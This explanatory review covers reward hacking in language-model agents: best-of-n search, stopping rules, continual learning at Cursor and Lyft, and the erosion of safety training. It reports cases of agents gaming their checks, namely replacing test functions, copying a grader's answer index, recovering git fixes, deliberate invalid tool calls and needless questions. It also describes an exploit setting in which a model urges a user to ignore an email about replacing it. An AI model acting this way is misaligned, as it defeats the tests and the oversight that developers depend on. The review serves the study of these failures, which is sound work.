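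The effect of a very large n depends on the proxy's errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the quality of the answer, Gui and colleagues prove that more candidates never hurt. If extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the selected answer eventually becomes no better than a random draw as n grows, because a very high score mostly reflects a large error. It can be worse than random if the errors are largest for bad answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a worst case in which the shortfall from the optimal policy is at least a constant times min(1, √(n·ε²)), where ε measures the reward model's error. Quadrupling n doubles this lower bound until it reaches its ceiling.

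### Rules for when to stop

The simplest formal rule is Simon's, which stops the search when an answer's score reaches a threshold. A second rule sets the threshold on the probability of success, which suits a search in which the agent cannot check its answers until later. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of being adequate, 29 attempts give the agent a 95% chance of at least one adequate answer, and it can stop there.

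Neither rule explains where the threshold should come from. The economist Martin Weitzman derived one from the cost of further search, using a puzzle known as Pandora's box. A chooser faces closed boxes with random prizes, pays to open each one, and may stop at any time and keep the best prize so far. When all the boxes are alike, the chooser should stop at the first prize v that reaches the value τ for which

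E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c,

where c is the cost of opening a box. At that value, the expected improvement from one more box exactly equals its cost. If prizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a box costs 0.005, then τ is 0.9 and the chooser opens ten boxes on average.

In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) apply this rule to language models, treating each generated answer as a box. The agent doesn't know the distribution of scores in advance, so their algorithm estimates it from the answers so far and sets a deliberately high threshold while the estimate is uncertain. Because scores vary widely between prompts, the algorithm compares each answer with an estimated 99th-percentile answer to the same prompt, and converts the difference into a probability that a user would accept the answer. In a "good enough" variant, the developer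 sets a target for this probability, such as 0.9, and doesn't have to put a price on computing.

In tests on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, the method matched the quality of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer generations for targets of 0.75 and above. The savings were largest for the strictest targets. Because quality was measured by the reward model's own scores, the result shows that stopping saves computing time, but not whether it avoids exploits.

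A comparison using evenly spread scores suggests that stopping the search within a task can help. An agent that accepts the first answer in the top 10% needs ten draws on average and gets an average rank of 0.95. Best-of-n needs 19 draws to reach the same average rank. The stopping rule has a higher KL divergence from the base model, at 2.3 nats against 2.0. But it makes no answer more than 10 times as likely as under the base model, while best-of-19 makes the highest-scoring answers almost 19 times as likely. If exploits sit at the extreme top of the proxy ranking, the stopping rule returns about half as many of them and is safer despite its higher divergence.

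Some designs combine a threshold with continued maximising. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that a model maximise one primary criterion and only meet thresholds on the others. For example, an agent might look for the most helpful answer among those that are harmless enough. The paper leaves open whether this reduces over-optimisation, and there is reason to doubt that it does. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies learned safety filters. Such a filter lets some unsafe answers through, and choosing the highest-reward answer among those that pass can favour those unsafe answers.

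### Aiming for a set amount

An agent that only has to reach a threshold, called a satisficer, can still maximise, because the maximum also meets the threshold. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong has objected that the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which acceptable option it will choose. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues remove some of this freedom by requiring the expected value of some quantity to equal a target, called an aspiration.

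Their agent starts with a fixed model of the world that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. It uses this model to compute the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from every state. If the target lies between the two, some policy can meet it. One crude method is to randomise between maximising and minimising, but this could be disastrous. Heitzig and colleagues point out that an agent with a target for the Earth's temperature might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

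Their algorithm avoids such extremes by adjusting the target at every step. It first gives each available action its own target, which is the current target or, if the action cannot reach that, the nearest value it can reach. The agent then picks one action whose target is at or below the current target and another whose target is at or above it, and randomises between them so that their targets average to the current one. After seeing the result, the agent moves the target to the same relative position within the range of totals that are now possible.

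In a version of their example, an agent should bring home four apples on average from a market that sells them in packs of three. It can buy one or two packs. If it walks, it always arrives before closing time, and it buys one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs otherwise. If it takes the bus, it arrives before closing time in only two cases out of three, so it must buy two packs whenever it does. Both plans average four apples, but the variance is 2 for walking and 8 for the bus.

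A maximising goal usually leaves only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, but an aspiration leaves many, so the designer can choose among them by other criteria, such as predictability or how much the agent changes its surroundings. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. It also shows that, with a single quantity, changing how targets pass from one state to the next gives a form of quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from a top fraction of its options.

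These guarantees hold only if the world model is correct. Heitzig and colleagues deliberately start with a fixed model and postpone learning, so their results concern how an agent acts within a task. They do not settle when training should end or whether the agent should learn from use. The agent shows restraint in its actions but does not necessarily search less, since it works out the best and worst achievable totals before it acts.

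### Searching on with more caution

A longer search also finds better answers, and stopping gives those up. The rival approach is to keep searching but distrust answers that look unusual. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* introduced a form of this that keeps the overall distribution of selected answers close to the base model's. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider that too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers as well as bad ones, so they penalise individual answers instead.

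They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so its error is a measure of unfamiliarity. The agent then chooses the answer with the highest value of

proxy score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used the same kind of error with the opposite sign, as a curiosity bonus that draws an agent towards new situations.

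Yu and colleagues trained the penalty on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two other benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its first column of results gives the highest score possible with the reward model alone if n were chosen perfectly.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
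|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the cautious search beat even the best stopping point, which is strong evidence that an agent need not stop early to avoid reward hacking. On the other benchmarks, adding the penalty to the reward model recovered only part of the loss, and stopping at the right n would have done better. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer did better still, which suggests that the reward model was a poor guide to those problems. A developer who knows that the proxy is weak on a new kind of task may still not know how to set λ for it.

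The penalty also works only if exploits are unusual. If training has taught the model to special-case failing tests, those answers are familiar enough to escape the penalty, and it falls on correct but original solutions instead. Stopping at the first answer that passes the tests doesn't require recognising exploits, as long as honest successes are much more common than exploits.

Soft selection is a milder form of caution, and its benefits in robotics look modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, with 75 candidates in each of 60 cases. No single setting both completed the most tasks safely and had the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error.

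### A threshold that the search can lower

A stopping rule protects against exploits only if the search cannot change the threshold. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm estimates its threshold from the answers already drawn, which is fairly safe when a frozen model draws them independently. But an agent that decides what to try next could, in principle, choose attempts that make the threshold easier to pass.

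Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, analyses this problem in automated searches for trading strategies. A language model proposes a strategy, tests it on past prices and revises it. The best of many strategies will look good by luck alone, so the search accepts a strategy only if its score exceeds

B = √V · K(N),

where N is the number of strategies tried, V is the variance of their scores, and K(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N). The threshold estimates the best score that luck would produce, and it is supposed to rise as the search goes on.

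Mediocre strategies can make it fall. One more strategy with an exactly average score raises K(N) slightly, but it reduces the variance by more. The threshold changes by a proportion of about

−(1/2N) · (1 − 1/ln N),

which is negative once N exceeds e, or about 2.7. After 50 trials, another 50 average ones would lower the threshold by more than a fifth. A search could therefore get a strategy accepted by padding its record with dull variations, without improving the strategy itself.

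Gençay proposes two defences. The developer can set a minimum variance before the search begins, which limits how far the threshold can fall, or can prevent the threshold from falling at all. The second defence removes the original benefit of padding but leaves a weaker incentive to add harmless filler instead of exploring. If a search already has an acceptable strategy, exploring further might permanently raise the threshold and disqualify that strategy.

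Gençay derived the effect mathematically and reproduced it in a controlled stress test, and describes it as an incentive that a particular search may not follow. In the main experiments, 36 of 37 searches with the threshold ended with no certified strategy, while all 16 without it ended with a reported strategy. No group's selected strategies had a return clearly different from zero on later data. A rule that stopped once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for several trials reached the same outcome after 8 or 9 trials, using about a twelfth of the full budget, though there was apparently little to find in these searches.

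A coding agent that can edit its own tests can lower the threshold more directly. The developer can prevent this by keeping the tests, the passing score and the attempt count in files the agent cannot change.

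## The case for learning throughout deployment

A coding agent with a frozen policy repeats its mistakes. If it misreads a new version of a software library on Monday, it will misread it the same way on Friday, even if thousands of users have rejected its edits in between. Those rejections are evidence of how to improve, but a developer who freezes the policy leaves them unused until the next round of training. Behdin and colleagues see little justification for freezing the policy whenever the agent still receives a usable reward, and their argument rests on a definition.

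### When the best agent never stops learning

Abel and colleagues, whose paper supplied the learning rule σ, define a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which "the best agents never stop learning". The best agents are those that score highest on a chosen measure among the policies their learning rule can reach. Checkers is not such a problem because it has been solved.

Suppose an agent's work alternates between two kinds of task every 100 tasks. One policy succeeds on 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second, and another does the reverse. Either policy succeeds 70% of the time if the developer freezes it. An agent that needs ten tasks to notice each change and switch policies succeeds 86% of the time. But if it takes more than 50 tasks to switch, it does worse than either frozen policy.

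A frozen policy would reach 90% if it could tell the two kinds of task apart. Whether a problem is continual therefore depends on which policies the agent can represent, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that no such all-purpose policy is attainable in most real deployments. The world is more complex than any agent's model of it (the Big World Hypothesis), and developers have limited time, computing power and data to search for a good policy.

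Four kinds of change also make frozen policies less effective: the agent's own effects on its surroundings, shifting conditions, revised goals and unfamiliar situations. Unfamiliar situations include "black swans", rare and very harmful events that the agent may wrongly treat as impossible. Behdin and colleagues regard such novelty as a normal part of deployment, whereas many engineers would treat it as a fault to detect and flag. They also cite a 2007 result by Richard Sutton and colleagues in which an agent that kept adjusting outperformed one that stopped, even though the environment's rules never changed, because the agent could see only part of its situation.

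Their second condition is that a reward signal must remain available after release, which they call "measurable deployment". A ride-hailing company can count completed rides and the developer of a coding assistant can count accepted suggestions, but a robot vacuum cleaner gets far less feedback in a home than in an instrumented factory. They advise developers to ask whether the system still receives such a signal, whether its performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. A developer who answers yes to all three loses performance by freezing the policy.

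If no reachable policy is best everywhere and the reward shows where the current one does badly, an agent that uses the reward can outscore one that ignores it. That argument is sound, but "best" here means best by the chosen measure. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to signals that can be trusted, and give click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback. A company can count all of these accurately, yet each is a proxy reward that the agent may learn to exploit. The developer has to keep repairing the proxy because an agent that never stops learning keeps optimising it.

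Advocates of learning throughout deployment point to the risks of frozen policies. They also answer the safety objection by noting that researchers have developed many methods for learning safely, that some agents have learned to act cautiously when they see something new, and that a learning agent could adapt to new safety rules without a developer training another model from scratch. They want developers to monitor a learning system constantly and keep a fallback policy ready in case it misbehaves. These arguments show that freezing is not automatically safe, but a learning agent could still be more dangerous than a frozen one. Which is safer depends on how often the learning agent changes and what developers check before each change.

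### Cursor Tab, Lyft and robots

Cursor Tab, the system that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Behdin and colleagues report that training on users' live reactions let it show 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative change, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so they got roughly as much help with fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and ignored 75, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and ignore about 54.

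This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that learning must never stop. To show that, Cursor would have to compare Tab with a version trained on the same live data and then frozen, and measure how quickly the frozen version fell behind. The update cycle is short partly because Tab's training method, policy gradient, uses the current model's behaviour to estimate how to change the weights, so reactions to an older version soon stop being useful. Behdin and colleagues distinguish this algorithmic need for fresh data from any need to keep up with a changing world.

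Lyft's system decides which driver to send to each rider, hundreds of millions of times a year. Every match moves a driver across the city and changes which matches are possible next, so the system's own actions are the main source of change. Earlier matching systems typically used a fixed policy that engineers recalibrated offline. The version Lyft deployed in 2021 continually uses the outcomes of recent matches to update its estimates of how valuable each new match will be. According to Behdin and colleagues, drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and Lyft earned over $30 million more in annual revenue.

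Before the full rollout, Lyft ran switchback experiments, in which the whole market alternates between the old policy and the new one. Assigning individual riders at random would not have worked as well, because both groups would have drawn on the same drivers. The experiments therefore measured the effect of switching a whole market to the new system, but they did not separate the benefit of continued learning from the benefit of a better starting policy. Lyft's reward is also unusually close to what the company wants, since a completed ride is easy to verify and hard to fake.

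The third case concerns robots. Engineers often train a robot's policy in simulation, where friction, lighting and delays differ from those of the real machine, so the policy performs badly on the hardware. Better methods have cut the number of real-world samples needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000. Behdin and colleagues reply that this makes training more efficient but leaves the robot unable to adapt once its joints wear. This is stronger evidence that fixed policies fail than that robots should keep learning indefinitely, because an engineer could collect another 5,000 samples whenever accuracy drops.

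### From a user's reaction to new weights

Cursor later used the method it had developed for Tab to train Composer, a much larger agent that runs commands and edits many files. Its main reason was that simulated training could reproduce a programmer's computer far better than it could reproduce the programmer. In the five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe, software on users' machines records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor's data systems turn those responses into rewards, and the training system adjusts all the weights to make well-received behaviour more likely and badly received behaviour less likely.

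The new weights could still be worse in some unexpected way, so Cursor tests them before release, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench. Users may work with several versions of Composer in a day.

The speed keeps the training data fresh. Training on reactions to an old version would be less stable and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. But individual reactions are noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need very large batches to see any progress. Only a developer with very many users can collect that much data so quickly, which limits who could copy the method.

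The gains Cursor measured on Composer 1.5 were small. The share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%. If that increase is relative, users who previously kept 80 of every 100 edits would now keep about 82. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by about 3%, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are based on the same kind of user reactions as the rewards, so they are weak evidence of whether the code was better in ways that users didn't notice.

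### Two exploits learned from customers

Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, which taught Composer to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarding those examples probably seemed like ordinary data cleaning.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average. The updates make honest attempts at such tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all actions must sum to one, other actions become more likely. Cursor had discarded the examples with broken calls, so no update ever reduced the probability of a broken call, and such calls could become more common without earning any reward.

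Cursor fixed the flaw by keeping these examples and scoring them as failures. In the hypothetical case, a broken call now scores −1, so an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

Composer's other exploit was to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and asking the user to clarify a request involved no edit that could lose points, so Composer began to put off risky edits by asking questions. If a good edit earned 1, a bad one −2 and a question 0, an agent should edit only when its chance of being right was above two in three. It would still make the edits it was fairly sure of. Composer's incentive was worse, because a quirk in its reward function meant that asking never became less attractive than editing, however rarely it edited. Without intervention, its rate of editing would have collapsed.

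Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it, though they don't describe the quirk or the new formula. This repair must have been harder to get right than the first, because a broken tool call is always a failure but a question is sometimes the best response. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and a flat penalty on questions would have encouraged it to guess.

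### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, since the model can exploit any weak point in how Cursor collects data or computes rewards. But they also claim that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want working software and will object if the model cheats, whereas a simulation would just give it a higher score. Cursor can then use each exploit to improve the reward.

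There is some independent reason to involve real users in training. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to raise its reward. Live training removes that particular cue. But the regression tests presumably run in simulated environments too, so a model could pass them and still behave differently with customers.

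The claim about users rests on Cursor's own account, and Cursor sells the product. Cursor has published two exploits that it found, but readers can't tell from these how many it missed. Users' objections also didn't clearly expose either one. Cursor's monitoring caught the needless questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the broken calls.

Users also overlook some faults. A programmer will notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but may miss a fix that handles only the tested input, or a security hole that nobody attacks for a year. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, usually before a slow-acting defect does any harm. Edits that stay in the codebase are a good sign if someone has read them, but unread edits stay there too. Over many updates, training could therefore favour faults that are hard to see over obvious ones.

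Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours, with users judging the finished result instead of each edit. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer. It would have the advantage of showing whether the whole job succeeded, but a user who returns to a large finished change is probably less likely to examine every part of it.

### Tested releases and immediate updates

Composer's weights do not change between releases, so Cursor's loop is a rapid series of frozen policies, each of which passed tests before it reached customers. An agent that updates after every interaction serves its thousandth user of the day with a policy shaped by the previous 999. Nobody has tested that policy, because the agent has only just updated to it.

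The difference between immediate and gated updates matters most when an exploit first appears. Suppose an exploit occurs in one task in 1,000, and each time it succeeds an immediate update raises its odds by half. After 17 successes, which would take about 3,000 tasks, it would appear in about half of all tasks. A service as busy as Cursor Tab handles that many requests in less than a second. Real updates are usually much smaller, but each success still makes the next one more likely. With gated updates, the exploit stays at one task in 1,000 until the next release. Training on the batch may still reinforce the exploit, but Cursor has a chance to find it in the logs or tests before the release, and can go back to the previous weights if it finds the exploit later.

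A driver's location is out of date within minutes, so Lyft would lose much of the benefit of learning from each match if it waited five hours to update. Lyft couldn't test every state the system would later pass through, so it tested the learning system as a whole before the rollout. Testing only the whole system is easier to accept when the system just chooses among available drivers than when it can run any command on a customer's computer.

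There is therefore less commercial evidence for immediate updating than the general argument for continual learning suggests. Both of Cursor's products learn through successive releases, and only Lyft's system updates as outcomes arrive. Behdin and colleagues count a gated loop as continual learning as long as it never ends, which is reasonable under their definition. But they also advise developers to treat saved models as evolving instead of as separate versions, while keeping a fallback policy available, which has to be a saved version that somebody has tested.

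Gating can also miss small losses that add up over many releases. Suppose Cursor's test suite had 1,000 tasks and Composer passed 90% of them. Chance alone would make two equally good versions differ by about 1.3 percentage points, so the tests could not detect a loss of 0.1 points. A five-hour cycle produces about 34 releases a week, and if each one lost 0.1 points, the week's total loss would be 3.4 points. Comparing each version with its predecessor would probably miss this decline, but comparing it with a fixed earlier version would probably reveal it.

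### Safety training under repeated updates

Gradual losses are a particular concern for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gathers evidence that this training is shallow, noting that it mostly changes the first few words of an answer and that fine-tuning on as few as ten hostile examples can undo it. Harmless training data can weaken it too. *SafeAnchor* (2026) adds that most defences protect a model during a single round of fine-tuning but do not address the damage from successive rounds.

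*SEABench* (2026) uses the term "endogenous misalignment" for damage that the update process itself causes under realistic feedback, with no attacker. For example, an agent may learn from satisfied users to comply too readily, or turn a shortcut that was harmless in one task into an unsafe habit.

One estimate of how quickly such drift occurs lacks the evidence cited for it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites simulations by Lam and colleagues for its claim that agents that keep learning may diverge significantly after about 1,000 interactions. But *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains no such simulations. It proposes a design for controlling what agents store in memory, derives a bound on how errors accumulate there, and leaves its hypotheses for others to test.

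Lam and colleagues cite Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) for the idea of goal drift. In its 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and nearly half of the agents had drifted from their original task by 600 interactions. These figures come from a model of how agents might behave, not from measurements of deployed systems. Rath also defines drift as a change in behaviour without any change to the weights, so the figures would apply as much to a frozen agent as to a learning one and are not evidence about continual learning.

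Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence about weight updates in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples of people asking for help and getting answers, then measured how often attacks with harmful requests succeeded. They also compared ways of choosing the examples based on how much each one would change the model's weights.

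| Training examples | Attack success, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Strongest pull | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Medium pull | 5.8% | 4.9% |

With randomly chosen examples, attacks became about six times as successful on one model and three times as successful on the other, although nothing in the data was harmful. The most damaging examples tended to have very short answers. Safety-trained models usually write at length, so learning to answer in a word or two forces a large change. The models also moved back towards their behaviour before safety training.

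The damage remained substantial over a longer sequence of tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning on four tasks, attacks on a third model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded 16.6% of the time. When Bach and colleagues trained only on examples with a medium pull, the rate was between 2.7% and 6.6%, depending on how many examples they kept. Choosing the examples with the weakest pull made the model even safer, but lowered its performance on the new tasks by 1.8 points.

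Bach and colleagues also draw on earlier work suggesting that safe settings of the weights form a "basin" with sharp edges. Small changes inside the basin barely affect refusals, but a model that crosses the edge loses them abruptly. If that is right, a developer could release 30 updates that pass a refusal test and then find that the 31st fails badly, so a good record would be weak evidence that the next update is safe.

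These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy a given answer. Composer learns by reinforcement, from rewards on its own attempts, which may erode safety less. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that reinforcement learning preserves refusals better in mathematics and coding when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and a program can check the answers. Cursor's live rewards come from users' reactions, which no program can check in that way. The fine-tuning results show that repeated updates can erode safety, but not how fast a loop like Composer's would erode it.

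User feedback is unlikely to reveal this kind of erosion. Someone who makes a harmful request and gets what they asked for has no reason to complain, and may even send the training system a positive signal. Cursor would have to test for it by giving every new version the same set of harmful requests and comparing its refusals with those of the original release.

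## Whether exploits come from training or from search at run time

People who favour freezing the policy expect weight updates to cause most exploits, because an update can turn a rare cheat into a habit. People who favour short searches within a task blame selecting one answer from too many candidates. People who want the agent to keep learning accept that updates can spread exploits, but expect to find those exploits and train them away.

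### Finding an exploit and keeping it

Suppose a coding agent has a way of cheating its tests that it hits upon once in every 100,000 attempts, a probability of 0.00001 per attempt. In a training run of a million attempts, it would cheat ten times on average. The chance that it cheats at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000,

or about 99.995%. For a single task that allows 100 attempts, the same formula gives only 0.1%.

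A deployed agent that makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks makes a million attempts in total and will almost certainly cheat on at least one task. An exploit is as easy to find after release as before it if the number of attempts is the same.

A frozen agent keeps cheating on one task in 1,000, whereas training makes a cheat that scores well more likely. If each update doubled the exploit's odds, they would rise from 0.00001 to 0.66 after 16 updates and to 1.31 after 17, which is a probability of 57%. The agent would then cheat in most attempts, for every customer.

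This calculation treats attempts as independent, with the same probability on every task and try. It assumes that the loophole exists both in training and after release, and that the proxy reward is higher for the cheat than for honest work. It also assumes that every update doubles the odds, although early batches of attempts would rarely contain a cheat to reinforce.

Suppose instead that each update uses 1,000 attempts and doubles the odds of cheating only if at least one attempt is a cheat. The agent then needs about 100 updates to find its first cheat and about 210 in total before it cheats more than half the time, which is still well within a million attempts. The last seven updates raise the rate from 1% to 57%. A developer who checked the run every ten updates could see almost no cheating at one check and a policy that mostly cheats at the next.

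Testing before release would probably not reveal the exploit while it was rare. One attempt at each of the 3,000 trial tasks described earlier would have a 97% chance of missing it. Freezing the policy at that point would be a good decision, but the developer wouldn't know how good, and freezing it 200 updates later would preserve the exploit.

If the agent keeps learning after release, its attempts at customers' tasks also train it, so it can find new exploits and retain them. The same updates could remove an exploit if the developer noticed it and changed the reward. If the agent is frozen, the rate at which it uses an exploit stays the same, whether that is one in 100,000 attempts or one in two.

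### How training makes a rare exploit common

An experiment measured how often Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, exploited a loophole before and after training. Researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on LeetCode programming problems. The grading software called a function named run_tests(), which the loophole let the model replace with its own version. The prompt mentioned the function's name but did not point out the loophole.

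Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. When the run ended at step 200, 79% of its answers to a separate set of problems passed only because the model had replaced the tests. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the tests.

The researchers also trained copies of the model on the same problems with the loophole closed, and these copies hardly ever cheated. So reinforcement learning on programming problems was not enough to produce the exploit; the model also had to find it and earn reward for it. With the loophole open, the model's odds of cheating rose about 4,000-fold in 200 steps, or twelve doublings. This was much slower than one doubling per update, but fast enough to ruin a run that lasted about three hours.

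Further runs tested whether updates can also keep an exploit rare. With a perfect detector that penalised every cheat, the final cheating rate was about zero. When the detector only removed cheats from the training data, the rate still rose to 0.9%, probably because the model kept earning reward for answers that were correct but also tampered with the tests. Cursor's discarding of Composer's broken tool calls had a similar flaw. With penalties from a detector that was right 90% of the time, the average rate was 15%, and cheating became dominant in one run. These results support the case for continued learning only where the developer can reliably recognise the exploit.

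EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured how an exploit rate grows between those two ends. It trained the model GPT-OSS-20b to copy examples of cheating on programming problems, saved the weights at intervals, and tested each saved version on kinds of cheating absent from the examples.

| Saved version | Share of attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.45% |
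| 25 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 76 | 35% |
| 100 | 44% |
| 228 | 61% |

The odds grew unevenly, rising almost fifty-fold between versions 25 and 76 but only doubling between versions 100 and 228. Exploits also started from different probabilities. Four kinds, generally the more complicated ones, never appeared before version 25. A developer who measures the rate of one familiar exploit therefore learns little about when another will appear.

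The early cheats also looked accidental. In 35 of the 56 successful cheats at version 15, the reasoning contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At version 44, this was true of only about one in six. If reinforcement learning follows the same course, an agent may stumble on an exploit while trying to do the task honestly and seek it out only after training has rewarded it. The experiment used supervised examples, and the problems contained hints about the loophole, so it is better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how an agent first discovers a loophole.

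EleutherAI hoped to detect exploits while they were still too rare to observe. It started the model off with a few words of reasoning that lead towards a cheat, counted how often the model went on to cheat, and scaled the count down by how unlikely the model was to write those words unprompted. Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. The trend in the estimates did predict which kinds of cheating would spread, although that test mostly involved distinguishing a model trained to cheat from models trained on other data.

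New exploits can also appear late in the training of a large coding model. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on bugs from real GitHub projects, where a later version of the code may contain the fix. Earlier agents had looked up the fix in the project's history. The developers removed the branches, tags and remote links that made this possible, but as the agent became more capable in later stages of training, it learned many new ways to recover the fix using other commands in git, the program that stores the history.

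The developers then added a mechanism to block such exploits. During training with this blocker, the agent's average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130. Training therefore lengthened the search within each task and also changed what the agent looked for. A limit of 100 turns would have stopped such an agent from finding an exploit on turn 120, but without the training the agent would probably not have continued that long.

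### What reasoning training changes

These cases all involve exploits that an agent encountered in training, or similar ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examines whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to use exploits in general. The researchers built eight settings, five of which do not involve coding.

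| Setting | The exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the conversation from an angry customer more often than from a friendly one |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email that suggests replacing the assistant |
| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota |
| Easy programming problem | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
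| Hard programming problem | The same, with a harder problem |
| Multiple choice, known score | Choosing a wrong answer because the grader favours it |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that carries a high reward |

They compared four pairs of open models. Three pairs each matched an ordinary model with a version that its developer had trained further, using reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 this way, Mistral made Magistral 1.2 from Medium 3, and Alibaba made QwQ-32B from Qwen 2.5 32B. In the fourth pair, from the OLMo family, the earlier model had already learned to imitate other models' reasoning.

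The exploit rate rose in every pair, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. The OLMo pair had the 32% rise, the smallest, as one would expect, and the next smallest was 56%. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Most reasoning training at the time used mathematics and coding problems, so the larger rise in coding fits the idea that models had learned exploits during that training. The smaller rise in other settings suggests that some of the tendency to exploit carries over to unrelated work.

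Some of the increase reflects greater ability. Before reasoning training, models often made too little progress in complicated settings such as data entry to have a chance to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also say they cannot tell how much of the increase comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the style of reasoning it teaches. The Qwen 3 4B runs separated these two causes by closing the loophole in one group, and the reward for cheating accounted for nearly all of the increase in those runs. But the runs were short, used one loophole and had the model answer without extended reasoning, so they do not show what long reasoning training does by itself.

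Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then varied how much a model could reason at run time, with its weights fixed. For Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they raised the reasoning allowance from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), and for OpenAI models and Gemini 3 Pro, they changed the effort level from low to high. All six models exploited more with the increased reasoning, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits. In the sales setting, for example, extra reasoning made the Claude models more honest and made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro less so. The two Claude models had their highest exploit rate, or tied for it, with no reasoning.

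If every stretch of reasoning were an independent chance to find a rare exploit, more than six times as much reasoning should have raised the exploit rate about six-fold. The observed effect was far weaker, which seems to favour training as the main source, though this evidence is limited because the researchers deliberately made the exploits easy to carry out. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt even included the answer that would score highly. These settings test whether a model will take a shortcut it can already see, so they provide little evidence about how longer search helps a model find a well-hidden one.

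*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used tasks that an agent could complete honestly, such as extracting records from server logs or speeding up a program, but the files around each task offered shortcuts. In one run, for example, o3 found the grader's index of correct answers in a neighbouring folder and copied it, which took two tool calls instead of about eight. The agents could not retry a failed task, so repeated attempts do not explain the differences between agents.

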